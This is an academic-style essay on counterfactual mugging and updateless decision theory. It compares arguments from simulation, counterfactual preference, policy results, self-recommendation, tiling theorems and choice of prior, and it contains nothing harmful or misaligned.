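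None of these failures affects counterfactual mugging, where one answer determines one payment. The difficulty there is that the victim has seen tails, whereas the driver can't tell where he is because both exits look the same. Cooper and colleagues note that CDT can miss the best policy even in a twin prisoner's dilemma if the twins have differently coloured shoes, because each then knows she isn't the other. They therefore allow an agent to give credence to being something whose observations differ from its own. Nesov's victim would have to do the same if Omega's prediction on heads involved nobody who seemed to see tails.

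An agent could adopt such a belief because it leads to good decisions. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* describes how people commonly test rules for self-location by asking whether the acts they lead to look reasonable "when we step back". If stepping back means returning to the ex ante standpoint, an agent who chooses its beliefs this way can't then cite them as a reason to trust that standpoint. Cooper and colleagues do require an agent's beliefs about its location to be independent of what it wants. That rules out believing it is a copy just because the belief would be useful, but it gives the agent no evidence that it is one.

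### Caring about what happens on heads

An updateful agent can also pay when it is certain that it is real and that the coin landed tails, if it cares enough about the heads outcome. If it values a dollar on heads as much as w dollars on tails, it pays when w is above 0.01, as in Leong's game.

An EDT agent that cares about the other outcome takes its payment as evidence that Omega pays out on heads. A CDT agent with the same concern still refuses, because its payment on tails has no effect on what happens on heads.

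Caring about the other outcome is easiest to understand if you think it really occurs somewhere, perhaps in another branch of many-worlds physics, so that the $10,000 goes to someone who exists. If you think there is a 10 per cent chance that this person exists, and you care about her money one-fifth as much as your own, w is 0.02 and you should pay. But in Nesov's version nearly all branches show tails, and if fewer than about 1 in 101 show heads, even someone who cares equally about every branch should refuse.

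Someone who cares only about money he will actually have may ask why he should start caring about money he would have had if the coin had landed heads. Before the toss he had a good reason, since starting to care would be one way of binding himself to pay. After tails, it would only cost him $100. A payer might reply that this person did care about the heads outcome before the toss and has since stopped. But the person can say that he always wanted as much money as possible in whichever world turned out to be actual, and gave heads half the weight because he thought it had an even chance of being that world. On this account, his preferences have not changed.

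To match UDT in general, the weight w that a person gives the heads outcome would also have to follow the odds she assigned before the toss, unlike an ordinary preference. It must be 1 for a fair coin, but one-third for a coin that lands heads a quarter of the time. This makes w look more like the prior than a preference, and Stastny remarks that one way to describe being updateless is as having preferences about counterfactual worlds.

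### Whether the preference is coherent

Statisticians have argued over similar preferences. A doctor may think it worse to kill a patient with a new drug than to let the patient die on the standard treatment when the drug would have saved him. Her utilities can express this preference only if they depend on what would have happened under the treatment she didn't choose.

Critics of such utilities give an example from Russian roulette. One gun kills with probability 1/6 and the other with probability 1/7. Suppose you assign a value of 1 to surviving with the first gun when the second would have killed you, 1/2 to surviving with the second when the first would have killed you, and 0 to any other result. If the two outcomes are independent, the first gun has an expected value of 5/42 and the second only 3/42, so you should choose the gun that is more likely to kill you. Some critics concluded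 that these utilities violate the standard axioms of expected utility and could turn someone into a money pump.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that this depends on what the preferences are about. They let an outcome include the act, what happened, and what would have happened under each alternative. They then apply the four usual axioms to lotteries over these fuller outcomes:

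- The person can compare any two lotteries.
- Her ranking is transitive.
- If she prefers one lottery to another, she still does when the same third lottery is mixed into both.
- Small enough changes in probability do not reverse a strict preference.

She satisfies all four axioms exactly when she maximises the expected value of some utility function over the fuller outcomes. Proving that she must ignore what would have happened requires a fifth axiom, that she is indifferent to it. The critics can still find intransitive choices if they describe her options only by what actually happens.

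Gustafsson similarly counted the fairness of the toss as part of the outcome in the case of Machina's mother. This shows that someone who refuses to pay can't dismiss concern for the heads outcome as incoherent merely because that outcome did not happen.

The result gives the payer little else. Koch and colleagues consider what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently, whereas the mugging depends on how else the coin could have landed. One can apply the same four axioms to pairs of the money you have and the money you would have had on heads, but they then allow w to be 1, 0.001, zero or even negative, as for someone who resents the good luck he might have had. They also leave open whether anyone has a reason to hold one of these preferences.

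The axioms also leave open whether it makes sense to care about impossible outcomes. In a mugging over a digit of pi, you can assign a utility to what Omega would have paid had the digit been odd, but nobody in any possible world receives that money. Stastny calls intrinsic preferences about such cases nonsensical. He notes that Omega might have played the opposite game in some other world, asking for money when the digit is odd, which would link your choice to a payment someone really gets. This would help only if such a world exists.

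A commenter on his post suggests thinking of it as a negotiation between versions of you. You know the digit is even, so you don't care about the version who knows it is odd. But a third version, who doesn't know the digit, does care about that version, and you care about the third. This explains how concern might pass from one version to another, provided you already defer to the version who knows less. Someone who sees no reason to go by what they believed before working out the digit won't accept that deference.

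### Updateful reasons for an updateless act

The simulation argument does well on the first three of the four tests but not on the last. An updateful reasoner can accept that he might be a copy without having any view on whether to give Omega the $100, and the argument applies to him even if he is born into the problem. It also doesn't justify just any rule, as long as he has some evidence that he may be a copy. Omega is known to predict people, so the possibility of a copy is worth considering, but nothing suggests that a stranger in a green hat is running one. On the last test, the trouble is that the argument changes a fact of the case, because Nesov's victim knows how the coin landed and someone who may be a copy does not.

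The argument from preference also covers people born into the problem, but it fails the third test as well as the fourth. Any act becomes rational if we add a strong enough desire for it or its results. The man who chooses alphabetically would be choosing well if he cared most about alphabetical order.

People who believe they may be simulated, or who care about the other outcome, should already pay Omega under their updateful theory, so this gives them no reason to adopt UDT. The two theories differ when you have neither the belief nor the preference. If you learn that Omega bases its predictions on a questionnaire you filled in at school, and you care only about money you will actually have, you should still pay the $100 under UDT, but neither argument gives you a reason to.

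## Judging decision rules by results and by self-approval

If someone is certain that he is real, knows that the coin landed tails and cares only about money he will actually have, he needs another kind of reason to pay. A payer may try to give him one by comparing whole decision rules instead of single acts. Two standards look neutral enough for comparing rules. A good rule should get good results, and it shouldn't lead the people who follow it to want a different rule.

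### Whom to count

Take again the 1,000 payers and 1,000 refusers who each meet Omega once, with half of each group seeing heads.

| People counted | Average payer | Average refuser |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | $4,950 | $0 |
| Those who saw heads | $10,000 | $0 |
| Those who saw tails | −$100 | $0 |

People who pay Omega do better than people who refuse if we count everyone, but worse if we count only those Omega asks for money. Demski and colleagues suggest thinking of UDT as utilitarianism applied to your possible selves, which amounts to counting everyone. Someone who refuses will want to know why he should be a utilitarian about selves who don't exist.

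We might settle whom to count by asking what makes a comparison of earnings fair. Gallow (2019) explores this question in *Riches and Rationality*, through a dialogue between two contestants in a version of Newcomb's problem. Erica took one box and won $1,000,000, while Chloe took both and won $10,000. Erica thinks her winnings are evidence that she chose well. Chloe reminds her of an earlier round, in which Fred saw $100 in one transparent cup and $10 in another, and took only the $100. The predictor had left the first cup empty for Erica, so she got only $10.

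Erica answers that Fred had a better choice available than she did, which doesn't make him more rational. She thinks we should compare people's earnings only if they have the same options, evidence and desires. Chloe adds that they must also have the same opportunities, so it would be unfair to compare someone who usually finds a million dollars in the box with someone who usually doesn't.

Both conditions favour the refuser, because the payers who collect $10,000 on heads never have to decide whether to pay. The payer can object that only an updateful reasoner would insist on comparing people with the same evidence. He can also point to a game where that comparison gives the wrong answer.

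*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2009) discusses a betting game devised by the philosopher Frank Arntzenius. The Yankees have a 90 per cent chance of beating the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before you bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win or lose your bet. An EDT agent then bets on the Red Sox whatever it hears, because it would rather win $2 than $1 and rather lose $1 than $2.

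Suppose that 1,000 people back each team. Red Sox backers who hear that they will win do better by $1 each than Yankees backers who hear the same, and the difference is also $1 among those who hear that they will lose. Yet the Yankees backers make $700 in total and the Red Sox backers lose $700.

This happens because what people hear depends on how they will bet. Nine-tenths of the Yankees backers hear that they will win, compared with one-tenth of the Red Sox backers, and comparing only people who heard the same thing leaves out this difference. So it isn't always fair to compare only people with the same evidence. But the betting game gives little support for paying Omega, because paying doesn't change the chance of seeing tails. Omega's coin lands tails for half the payers and half the refusers. Comparing only people who saw tails leaves out the payers' winnings on heads, but it doesn't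 leave out a difference like the one between the two groups of bettors.

### Why policy selectors might be expected to win

Soares and Fallenstein claim that agents who select policies outperform agents who condition on what they observe. Their reason is that a policy selector can always act as if it were conditioning on its observations, but the reverse isn't always possible.

This argument is partly right. A policy selector can consider the policy that an updateful agent would carry out, so it will never adopt a policy with a lower ex ante value than that one. But having more policies to choose from guarantees a better result only by the measure the agent uses to choose. A UDT agent could adopt a policy of refusing to pay Omega, which would leave it $100 better off after tails, but it doesn't because it ranks policies by their ex ante value. So among agents who see tails, it can still do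 worse than an updateful agent, even though it could have imitated one.

Their blackmail example makes this easy to miss. A researcher can release a computer virus that will cost an AI agent $150 million unless it pays him $100 million. The virus would hurt him too, so he reads the agent's code and releases the virus only if he is confident that the agent will pay. If his predictions are always right, an agent that would refuse never faces the threat.

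Suppose instead that he mistakenly threatens 1 in 100 of the agents that would refuse. Refusers then lose $1.5 million on average, while agents that give in lose $100 million. But a threatened agent that refuses loses $150 million, $50 million more than one that gives in.

It would be perverse to judge a policy of refusing blackmail only by the few agents who are blackmailed anyway, since it protects everyone else who follows it. With blackmail, as in the baseball game, an agent's policy affects what it is likely to observe. In counterfactual mugging, paying Omega doesn't make tails any less likely, so someone can count every agent when judging a response to blackmail and still count only those who saw tails when judging whether to pay.

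### Testing decision theories like medicines

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, gives the most careful defence of judging decision theories by their results. He compares a decision theorist to a pharmaceutical researcher, who changes one thing and measures what difference it makes. If we vary the act in Newcomb's problem while holding the contents of the boxes fixed, taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more. If we instead vary the decision theory people follow, the predictor responds to the change, and people whose theory recommends taking one box tend to get the million.

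Greene argues that we should vary the theory. False beliefs, limited abilities and bad luck can all prevent people from getting what they want, but he finds it odd to think of their rationality as a further hindrance. He therefore considers experiments in which people have accurate beliefs and unlimited time to think. He also requires that rewards depend on what people's theories lead them to do, not on which theory they hold. If a demon kills everyone who follows CDT, that doesn't count against CDT, just as poisoning the patients who take a flu treatment wouldn't count against the treatment.

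The experiment starts when a person could adopt a theory. Nesov's victim may have followed his theory for years before Omega examined him, so Greene's method can apply to him even though he heard of the game only after the toss. The method doesn't apply if Omega made its prediction before he was born. Greene says an experiment on such a case would test whatever produces agents, not the agents' rationality.

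According to Greene's *Rationality and Success* (2013), ordinary decision theory requires agents to privilege the perspective they have when they decide. Starting the experiment this early already departs from that requirement, so someone who accepts it will not regard the starting point as neutral.

Even if Greene accepts the early start, his method doesn't settle counterfactual mugging, which his paper doesn't discuss. An experimenter has to control for anything the theories under test don't affect, and no decision theory affects how Omega's coin lands. The experimenter could control for the coin by making sure that half of each group sees heads, in which case payers gain $4,950 on average. Or he could consider only tosses that land tails, since the victim knows his coin landed tails, in which case payers lose $100 each.

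Both are ordinary ways to control for something, and they often lead to the same conclusion. In the Smoking Lesion, Greene supposes that the same percentage of people have the lesion whatever theory they follow. He could have reached the same conclusion by considering only people with the lesion, since smoking gives them pleasure and doesn't cause their cancer. But in the mugging, the result depends on how we control for the coin.

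A similar problem arises in medicine when a drug cures people who have one form of a gene and harms people who have another. If a test shows that the drug would harm a patient, its good average result is no reason to give it to her. A payer can reply that doctors can give the drug only to the people it helps, whereas nobody can collect the $10,000 on heads unless they would pay on tails. That difference explains why paying was the best plan before the toss, but it doesn't give the victim a reason to care about the average now.

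### A policy-maker's average

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that writers often claim one theory outperforms another without defining good performance. He proposes a measure based on a hypothetical policy-maker who can make everyone in a population follow the same decision theory d, perhaps through education. U(d) is the utility that a randomly chosen person would then have, and the theory's score is the expected value E[U(d)].

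Sjölander uses this measure to defend what he calls *personal decision theory*, which tells each person to maximise his own expected utility. He defines CDT as choosing the act that is best on average in the population. Suppose 60 per cent of people would be better off smoking, the rest would be worse off, and each person gets a utility of 1 for doing what is better for him and 0 otherwise. If everyone follows CDT with correct beliefs, everyone smokes and the average utility is 0.6. If everyone follows the personal theory, each person does what is better for him and the average is 1.

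He proves that no theory scores higher than the personal one under two assumptions:

- People have correct beliefs about whatever their theory tells them to maximise.
- A theory affects people's utility only through the acts it leads them to choose.

If both assumptions hold, each person's utility depends on his own act, so the average is highest when everyone does what is best for himself. Sjölander points out that the assumption about acts can fail in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor may respond to the theory someone follows. Let Δ be the amount by which making everyone follow CDT instead of EDT raises the chance that the predictor expects them to take both boxes. EDT scores higher if Δ is greater than the small prize divided by the large one, which is 0.1 per cent at the usual stakes.

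Sjölander does not address counterfactual mugging, but we can apply his measure to it. The assumption about acts fails here too, because what people receive on heads depends on what their theory would have led them to do on tails. Suppose we replace a theory that recommends refusing with one that recommends paying, and now let Δ be the resulting increase in the chance that Omega predicts payment. The replacement changes the average by 5,000Δ − 50 dollars, so paying scores higher when Δ is above 1 per cent. If Omega responds perfectly to people's theories, the average gain from paying is $4,950. A population following the personal theory gets nothing, because everyone who knows that his coin landed tails keeps his money.

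This score is an ex ante value, since it averages over people who see heads and people who see tails, but it can favor a different choice from UDT. Suppose Omega bases its predictions on a questionnaire that people filled in at school. Making them follow a new theory now can't change those predictions, so Δ is zero and refusing scores $50 more than paying. A UDT agent might still pay, because its answer now is evidence of what it wrote on the questionnaire.

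The policy-maker has a good reason to use an average, but a single victim doesn't have that reason. If thousands of people are going to play, about half of them will actually see heads, and the policy-maker can get them $10,000 each by teaching everyone to pay. He doesn't have to care about anything that never happens. A citizen who sees tails can think this was an excellent policy and still ask why he should hand over his own $100, since keeping it won't take money from anyone who saw heads.

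Sjölander's measure makes the disagreement clearer, but it also leaves us to decide which population the policy-maker is responsible for. If that population consists only of people whose coins land tails, a theory that recommends paying scores −$100 and one that recommends refusing scores zero.

### When a rule recommends another

The philosopher Brian Skyrms asked in 1982 whether a decision rule would recommend itself if we used it to choose a decision rule. Meacham makes the question precise. In his terms, a *comprehensive strategy* is a function that assigns an act to every decision problem. A rule is *self-recommending* relative to a set of beliefs and preferences if, from that perspective, it ranks the strategies its followers carry out among the best.

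Demski complained to Leong that any theory will approve of itself if we judge it by its own measure at the moment of each choice. Meacham's standard is harder to meet because he judges choices from a single perspective, though people will make them from several. In his example, Satan's Apple, Satan offers Eve infinitely many pieces of an apple, each half the size of the one before. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, but if she accepts infinitely many pieces she will lose Eden, which is worth 10. Accepting any one piece can't change whether she accepts infinitely many, so an updateful Eve accepts each piece when it is offered and ends up with −9. Before the first offer, she can see that stopping after 100 pieces would be much better.

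No predictor rewards irrational people in this story, so it's harder to blame Eve's loss on an unfair world. Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne instead blame it on her inability to bind herself. Meacham objects that someone with the power to bind herself faces a different decision problem. We still want to know what Eve should do without that power.

Meacham allows exceptions to the requirement that a decision rule recommend itself. Someone who expects to forget that a coin landed heads may prefer a strategy of always betting on heads, and this doesn't count against her decision rule. He makes similar exceptions for people who expect their desires to change or expect to depart from their rule. None of these exceptions covers an updateful agent waiting for Omega. It will remember everything, want the same things and follow its rule, yet it would prefer a rule that makes it pay.

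However, the answer may change once the agent can no longer affect what others do. Soares and Fallenstein consider a CDT agent that will be copied and then play a prisoner's dilemma against its copy. Before it is copied, the agent wants to rewrite itself to cooperate, because its copy will then cooperate too. If it misses the chance, it sees no reason to rewrite itself afterwards, because doing so would no longer change the copy. Similarly, an updateful agent no longer wants to become a payer once it has seen tails.

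### Why an updateless agent need not rewrite itself

Demski and colleagues call a set of properties *tiling* if an agent that has them has no motive to change them. They are interested in whether AI systems will keep their safeguards, but they also treat tiling as a condition of rationality for agents in general. In their view, a decision theory that recommends switching to another is in some sense inconsistent.

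Their theorem about UDT 1.1 concerns policies that include acts of self-modification. Suppose an agent's policy is to rewrite itself on Wednesday so that it will pay Omega, although it would otherwise refuse. The agent could get the same result by pretending to rewrite itself and then paying anyway. They define the *effective policy* of a policy π, written eff(π), as the policy that produces the same outward behaviour as π without any self-modification.

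They then assume *Policy Fairness*, under which two policies with the same effective policy have the same ex ante value. An agent may be punished for walking east, because it could have walked in another direction, but not for the programming language it was written in. Like Greene's condition on rewards, this rules out rewarding a way of thinking for its own sake. Omega meets the condition as long as its payment depends only on whether the agent would hand over the money.

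Write V(π) for the ex ante value of a policy, E[u | π], calculated from the agent's prior p. The proof has four steps:

1. Take any policy π that includes self-modification.
2. Its effective policy, eff(π), includes none. The effective policy of eff(π) is therefore eff(π) itself.
3. So π and eff(π) have the same effective policy, and by Policy Fairness V(π) = V(eff(π)).
4. Every self-modifying policy is therefore worth exactly as much as some policy without self-modification.

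UDT 1.1 selects a policy with the highest value of V, so it never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. It can achieve everything that rewriting would by choosing the policy its rewritten self would follow and carrying it out. An updateful agent can't do this, because by Friday it will choose using different beliefs.

### Trusting later choices

Demski and colleagues are not very satisfied with this theorem. UDT 1.1 chooses all its responses at once, so the agent never has to trust a decision it has yet to make. They want a theorem that covers agents that can't predict their later choices exactly, which they think is more realistic. UDT 1.0 seems better suited to this because it chooses one response at a time, while uncertain about the others.

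But a UDT 1.0 agent that gets stuck on the answer "$10" would have a reason to rewrite itself so that it says "$20" both times. The assumption of *Policy Coordination* rules this out. Under this assumption, if a policy is at least as good overall as the one the agent actually follows, then each response in that policy, judged on its own, is also at least as good as the response the agent actually gives.

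With this assumption and Policy Fairness, they prove that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying act. Suppose it did prefer one after some observation. By Policy Fairness, its effective policy is worth as much as its actual policy. By Policy Coordination, the effective policy's response to that observation must be at least as good as the self-modifying act. This response involves no self-modification, so the agent can't strictly prefer the self-modifying act.

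They are unhappy with this result too, because the agent trusts itself only through "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that it believes its own decisions are good. They then prove a third theorem, in which the agent knows that it will follow UDT 1.0 but doesn't know what it will choose. In this theorem, each self-modification can change only one response. The theorem also requires the agent to estimate the value of its best response as accurately as if it already knew that response, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

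### Stable but foolish

The prior enters the proof for UDT 1.1 through V. The agent uses the same prior to value π and eff(π). That prior has to satisfy Policy Fairness, but it doesn't have to be reasonable. If an agent's prior makes it almost certain that Omega's coin will land tails, the agent will refuse to pay, and the theorem applies to it just as it does to an agent that thinks the coin is fair.

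The agent can be stable even if it doesn't prefer policies with higher values. Suppose it chooses the policy with the *lowest* ex ante value. Since V(π) = V(eff(π)), no self-modifying policy can have a lower value than every policy without self-modification. This agent therefore never strictly prefers to rewrite itself either, although it will throw away money whenever it can. The man who chooses alphabetically can be just as stable if he alphabetizes whole policies by what they lead him to do, picks the first, and sticks to it.

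Stability is therefore evidence that an agent ranks policies consistently, but not that its ranking is good. The second half of Demski and colleagues' paper gives a less fanciful reason to distinguish consistency from quality. They consider agents with limited computing power, whose early beliefs about mathematics can be almost anything because they haven't had time to think. They call such a prior "terrible" and doubt that an agent should do whatever it would have committed to based on those beliefs. They suggest further conditions that a prior might have to meet, but don't yet have a tiling theorem for these agents.

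A sensible rule can also fail to recommend itself. If Omega gives people accurate beliefs as a reward for staying undecided about a coin they can see, the rule of believing what you see does not recommend itself before the toss, but it is still sensible. A payer can reply, as Gauthier did, that acts have no standard comparable to truth, but he then needs this claim as well as the claim that a good rule recommends itself.

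### Applying the tests to both standards

An updateful reasoner can accept every figure in the comparison of payers and refusers. The argument from results becomes circular only if the payer has no independent reason to count people who saw heads. The baseball game and the blackmail case give a reason to count everyone when people's policies affect what they observe, but policies don't affect Omega's coin. Greene's version can cover a victim who hears of the game after the toss, though not one whose behaviour Omega predicted before he was born. This version wouldn't justify an arbitrary rule, since choosing alphabetically works badly across a wide range of problems. It also needn't change anyone's preferences or the facts of the case.

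The argument from self-approval starts from a premise that an updateful reasoner could find attractive, because he can see from his own beliefs that he would prefer a different rule for future muggings. The argument changes neither his preferences nor the facts. But the alphabet man and the agent that prefers the lowest value both have stable rules, so the argument fails the third test unless the payer adds a reason to rank policies by what they are worth.

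Appealing to self-approval works less well on someone born into the problem. After tails, an updateful victim has no wish to become someone who pays in this game. The payer might say that a rule which fails the self-approval standard at any time is defective, so the victim should give it up now. The victim could agree and adopt UDT 1.1, with his current beliefs as a prior that he never updates. The theorem would apply to him from then on. He would pay in later muggings if he now thinks their coins are fair, but he would keep his $100 in this one because his prior already includes the fact that this coin landed tails. To persuade him to pay, someone would have to explain why his prior should come from before the toss.

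## Which earlier beliefs count

When Omega tosses a coin, hardly anyone disputes the prior. Someone who hears of the game only after the toss still knows that heads and tails were equally likely, so he can work out what paying would have been worth before the coin landed. But Omega could instead use a digit of pi, which could not have been different. People can then agree on every rule of the game and still disagree about the prior, and so about what paying was worth beforehand.

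### A mugging on a digit of pi

Suppose Omega says that it would have paid you $10,000 if the first digit of pi were even, provided that you would hand over $100 if it were odd. The first digit is 3, so Omega asks for the $100. You have known this digit since school and can't remember ever thinking that it might be a 2 or a 4. Paying seems absurd. It seems less absurd if Omega uses the trillionth digit, which is just as fixed as the first, because you don't know what that digit is.

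The table compares three agents. In each case the digit is in fact the unlucky one, so Omega asks for money.

| What the agent knows | Value of paying by its present beliefs | Value of paying by its earliest beliefs about the digit |
|---|---|---|
| It has not computed the digit and expects to meet Omega next week | +$4,950 | +$4,950 |
| It computed the digit last year, before it heard of the game | −$100 | +$4,950 |
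| It has known the digit for as long as it has had beliefs | −$100 | −$100 |

The expected gain of $4,950 applies only to an agent that has not calculated the digit. An agent that always knew the digit never held beliefs that favored paying, so if it uses the earliest beliefs it ever held, it will keep its $100 even under UDT. To make it pay, we would have to give it a prior it never held. According to *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, the thorny cases in decision theory call for something like "cooperating with your past self", but this agent has no past self that would have paid for a chance at the $10,000.

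The person in Nesov's counterfactual mugging had no earlier view of the game either, but he can base one on the coin, because a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads regardless of who is watching. He can't do this if a digit of pi replaces the coin, because the digit has no such chance. Demski suggests that a toss is fair if it seems to belong to a sequence that comes out half one way and half the other, with no pattern that an observer of limited intelligence can exploit. By this standard, the digits of pi are fair for someone calculating by hand but not for someone with a good enough computer.

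It is also hard to say what an agent that doesn't know the digit is supposed to know. A regular hexagon drawn inside a circle has a perimeter of three diameters, and a square drawn around the circle has a perimeter of four. Anyone who can follow this knows that pi starts with a 3. To think that the first digit is as likely to be even as odd, you would have to forget some simple geometry, and it isn't clear what else you would have to forget.

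*Doubts about Updatelessness*, an essay that grew out of a discussion with Demski, raises this problem for an idealised reasoner that estimates mathematical facts by many methods at once. To make such a reasoner believe a false digit, Omega would have to falsify everything connected with it, and eventually all of mathematics. If Omega falsifies only the most obvious calculations, its prediction will depend on how the reasoner calculates. Two reasoners that know the same things could then receive different payments because one uses a method that Omega missed. The essay concludes that the problem is unfair. The problem would also violate the Policy Fairness condition in Demski and colleagues' theorems.

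### How far back an argument can reach

The arguments for committing in advance and for adopting a self-approving rule both start from what an agent believes now. They can persuade the first agent in the table but not the second, which already knows the digit. So an argument from present beliefs supports being updateless only about what the agent learns later.

A payer who appeals to beliefs from further back has to explain why the second agent should go by odds it now thinks are wrong. It isn't enough that last year's odds were reasonable at the time. Someone who thought yesterday that a shop was as likely to be open as shut, and has since seen that it is shut, doesn't keep planning with yesterday's odds, even though they were reasonable.

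A payer might answer that the prior is no longer a guess about the digit. A comment under *Geometric UDT* describes probabilities in UDT as more like a "caring measure", which expresses how much an agent cares about each possible branch. The case for paying then relies on the agent's preferences instead of a belief the agent has given up, but someone who doesn't care about a world where pi starts with an even digit has no reason to start caring.

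### What Demski concedes to Leong

In his exchange with Leong, Demski accepts that it seems sensible to refuse a mugging on the first digit of pi. He says that even UDT leaves open how much information to put into the prior, and calls this a subjective question. For the fifth digit, he thinks nobody can say absolutely that an agent is right or wrong to pay.

He explains this by comparing an agent to a learner. No agent is perfect from the start, and one that refuses a few muggings before settling on paying is like someone who hedges her bets until she has seen enough evidence. That can be rational for a while, but he adds that refusing for a very long time doesn't feel good.

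His doubts about the one-shot case come from the same comparison. He thinks we should ask how an agent became confident that it was in a given problem, and that the best answer is that it learned this from similar situations. An agent facing a pure one-shot case has learned nothing yet, so he says any behaviour is reasonable.

Leong replied that he was asking about someone who is mugged only once, and that Demski's answer sounded a lot like saying it is reasonable not to pay. He agreed that agents have to learn, but said they can learn about Omega by watching other people or hearing reliable reports. He wanted to set aside how the agent got its information and ask what the agent should do with it.

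Leong is right that, given the concession that any behaviour is reasonable in a one-shot case, refusing is reasonable and "you should pay" is false of anyone in that position. Demski could say that Nesov's victim is not in that position, since he has lived in the world for years and knows about coins. But then his learning has to give him a reason to pay, and what he learns depends on how Omega plays. Suppose he plays 100 times and always pays. If Omega uses a fresh coin each time, he can expect to gain $495,000, and he will see that paying works. If Omega uses the same unlucky digit every time, he will pay $10,000 and receive nothing.

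### A prior that traps the agent

A bad prior can do more damage than a few lost payments. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto (2024) responds to people who expected superintelligent AI systems to avoid conflicts with one another simply by being updateless. He describes updatelessness as just committing to maximise expected value from the perspective of your prior, so a commitment made from a poor prior will be poor too.

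Soto's main example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver who waits to see what her opponent does can always avoid a crash, but an opponent who knows this will drive straight at her. She may therefore want to commit to driving straight before she has thought much about him. If both drivers reason this way, they crash. Soto points out that someone who has thought for three seconds doesn't yet know what she is missing.

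He argues that if you learn everything and then decide which information to use, the same problem arises in how you decide. If your method depends on what you have learned, other people can exploit it, and if it doesn't, you are being updateless.

Yudkowsky objected in the comments that updatelessness doesn't mean refusing to learn or fearing information. An updateless agent learns by reacting to news as its past self would have wanted, so it never needs to stay ignorant. Soto agreed and admitted that he had caricatured updateless agents as scared. He thinks the problem is that the agent decides from its prior which acts should depend on which information, and that prior may be wrong.

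One of his own examples shows that each of them is partly right. Suppose you expect a quiz host to ask whether the trillionth digit of pi is odd or even, and you also expect Omega to play its game with that digit. You can plan to use the digit in the quiz and ignore it when Omega asks for money. As Yudkowsky says, you don't need to be ignorant of the digit. But the plan works because you foresaw both uses, and people usually can't foresee every use for a piece of information.

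### Revising the prior

Macé, Clifton and Kollin's *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) proposes a remedy for agents that fail to foresee something. Their version of Chicken has a driver called Alice and an opponent who predicts her policy before he moves. Alice gets 0 if he swerves and she drives straight, −1 if she swerves while he drives straight, and −10 if they crash. A sane opponent will swerve if he predicts that she would drive straight whatever he did, while a crazy one never swerves.

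If Alice's prior probability that her opponent is crazy is p, a policy of always driving straight has an expected value of −10p for her. A policy of swerving whenever he drives straight has a value of −1, because even a sane opponent will then drive straight. She should therefore always drive straight if p is below 10 per cent. Suppose p is 1 per cent and she sees him coming straight at her. A sane opponent would have swerved, so she knows that he is crazy, but under UDT she still drives on and loses 10. The policy is worth that occasional loss if only 1 in 100 opponents is crazy. If half of them are, she loses 5 on average, but she will never change her policy if her prior is certain of the 1 per cent figure.

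Now suppose Alice has never thought of crazy opponents, and the idea occurs to her when she sees one driving at her. A *closed-minded* updateless agent ignores the new idea and keeps to its plan. An *open-minded* one replaces its prior with the prior it now thinks it should have had at the outset, then follows the policy that is best by that prior, still without updating on what it has just seen. If Alice decides she should have thought the two kinds of opponent equally likely, always driving straight is worth −5 and she swerves. If she decides she should have put p at 5 per cent, she drives on.

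Being open-minded can leave an agent open to exploitation. A sane opponent who foresees that Alice would change her mind can drive straight at her to give her the idea, and she then gets −1 when she could have had 0. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both avoid this kind of exploitation and follow the policy that is best by its revised prior. They think following that policy matters more.

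Macé and colleagues' proposal gives a definite answer to someone born into a counterfactual mugging, although they don't discuss the case. Nesov's victim learns at the same moment that the game exists and that the coin landed tails. If he is open-minded, he asks what probability he should have given to heads at the outset, answers one half, and pays. But he pays because he already goes by ex ante value, which they take as a motivation for their account and don't try to derive. In a mugging on the first digit of pi, he would have to ask what probability he should have given to an even digit before he knew any mathematics. They leave mathematical uncertainty, and the rules for setting priors in general, to later work.

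### Omega comes back every week

Demski made his own case for revising the prior in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (August 2024). Suppose you pay Omega $100 after a coin lands tails, and it then returns every week, forever, to ask for another $100 because of the same toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000 in every week in which it predicted that you would have paid after tails.

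Under the original prior, each payment is as good a deal as the first, so a UDT agent never stops paying. Over 50 years it pays $260,000, because it would have received $26 million if the coin had landed heads. Demski expects many readers to feel foolish by the hundredth week, and to feel worse if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin.

This example can't do much to persuade an opponent. Some readers said they were happy to keep paying, and one compared the case to a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment. Another would pay every time if the outcome depended on a coin flip, but was inclined never to pay if it depended on a digit of pi. In the comments under *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski conceded that the story conveys the intuition only to people who already have it.

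He finds another of his examples more persuasive. Suppose your prior gives a 50 per cent chance each to living on Earth and living in Lizard World, where lizards reward anyone whose policy is to act updatefully. You find yourself on Earth, and Omega asks for $100. If a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on Earth and the lizards' reward is worth more, then under UDT you should refuse, even after a lifetime on Earth without seeing a lizard. If your prior had given Lizard World only one chance in a million, a reward of $5 billion would still be enough to make refusing the better policy.

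So UDT agents pay Omega only if nothing else in their prior outweighs the $4,950. People who discuss the case usually guarantee this by giving the agent a prior that contains only Omega and a fair coin. Real agents need much broader priors to learn what kind of world they live in.

One commenter answered that updateful agents can have strange priors too. Someone who is convinced that God will reward her after death for not eating apples may avoid them all her life. Demski agreed but thinks the problem is worse for UDT. An updateful agent that becomes certain it is on Earth stops giving the lizards any weight, but a UDT agent gives them as much weight as before. Another reader suggested that worlds that punish updateful policies might cancel out the ones that reward them. Demski admitted that he had overstated his case but doubted that everything would cancel.

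He defines a condition called Eventual Learning to describe what is missing. Let P_t be the beliefs the agent would have at time t if it had updated on everything so far. At time t, the agent follows UDT using P_f(t) as its prior, where f(t) may lag behind t but grows without limit, so every fact eventually enters the prior.

For example, an agent might always use the beliefs it would have had a year ago. It would pay in Nesov's original case, because a year ago it would have considered heads and tails equally likely. If Omega returned every week with the same toss, the agent would pay for a year, at a cost of $5,200, and then stop. If Omega tossed a fresh coin every week, the agent would always pay. An adult following this rule would refuse to pay in a counterfactual mugging based on the first digit of pi, because they would already have known the digit a year ago.

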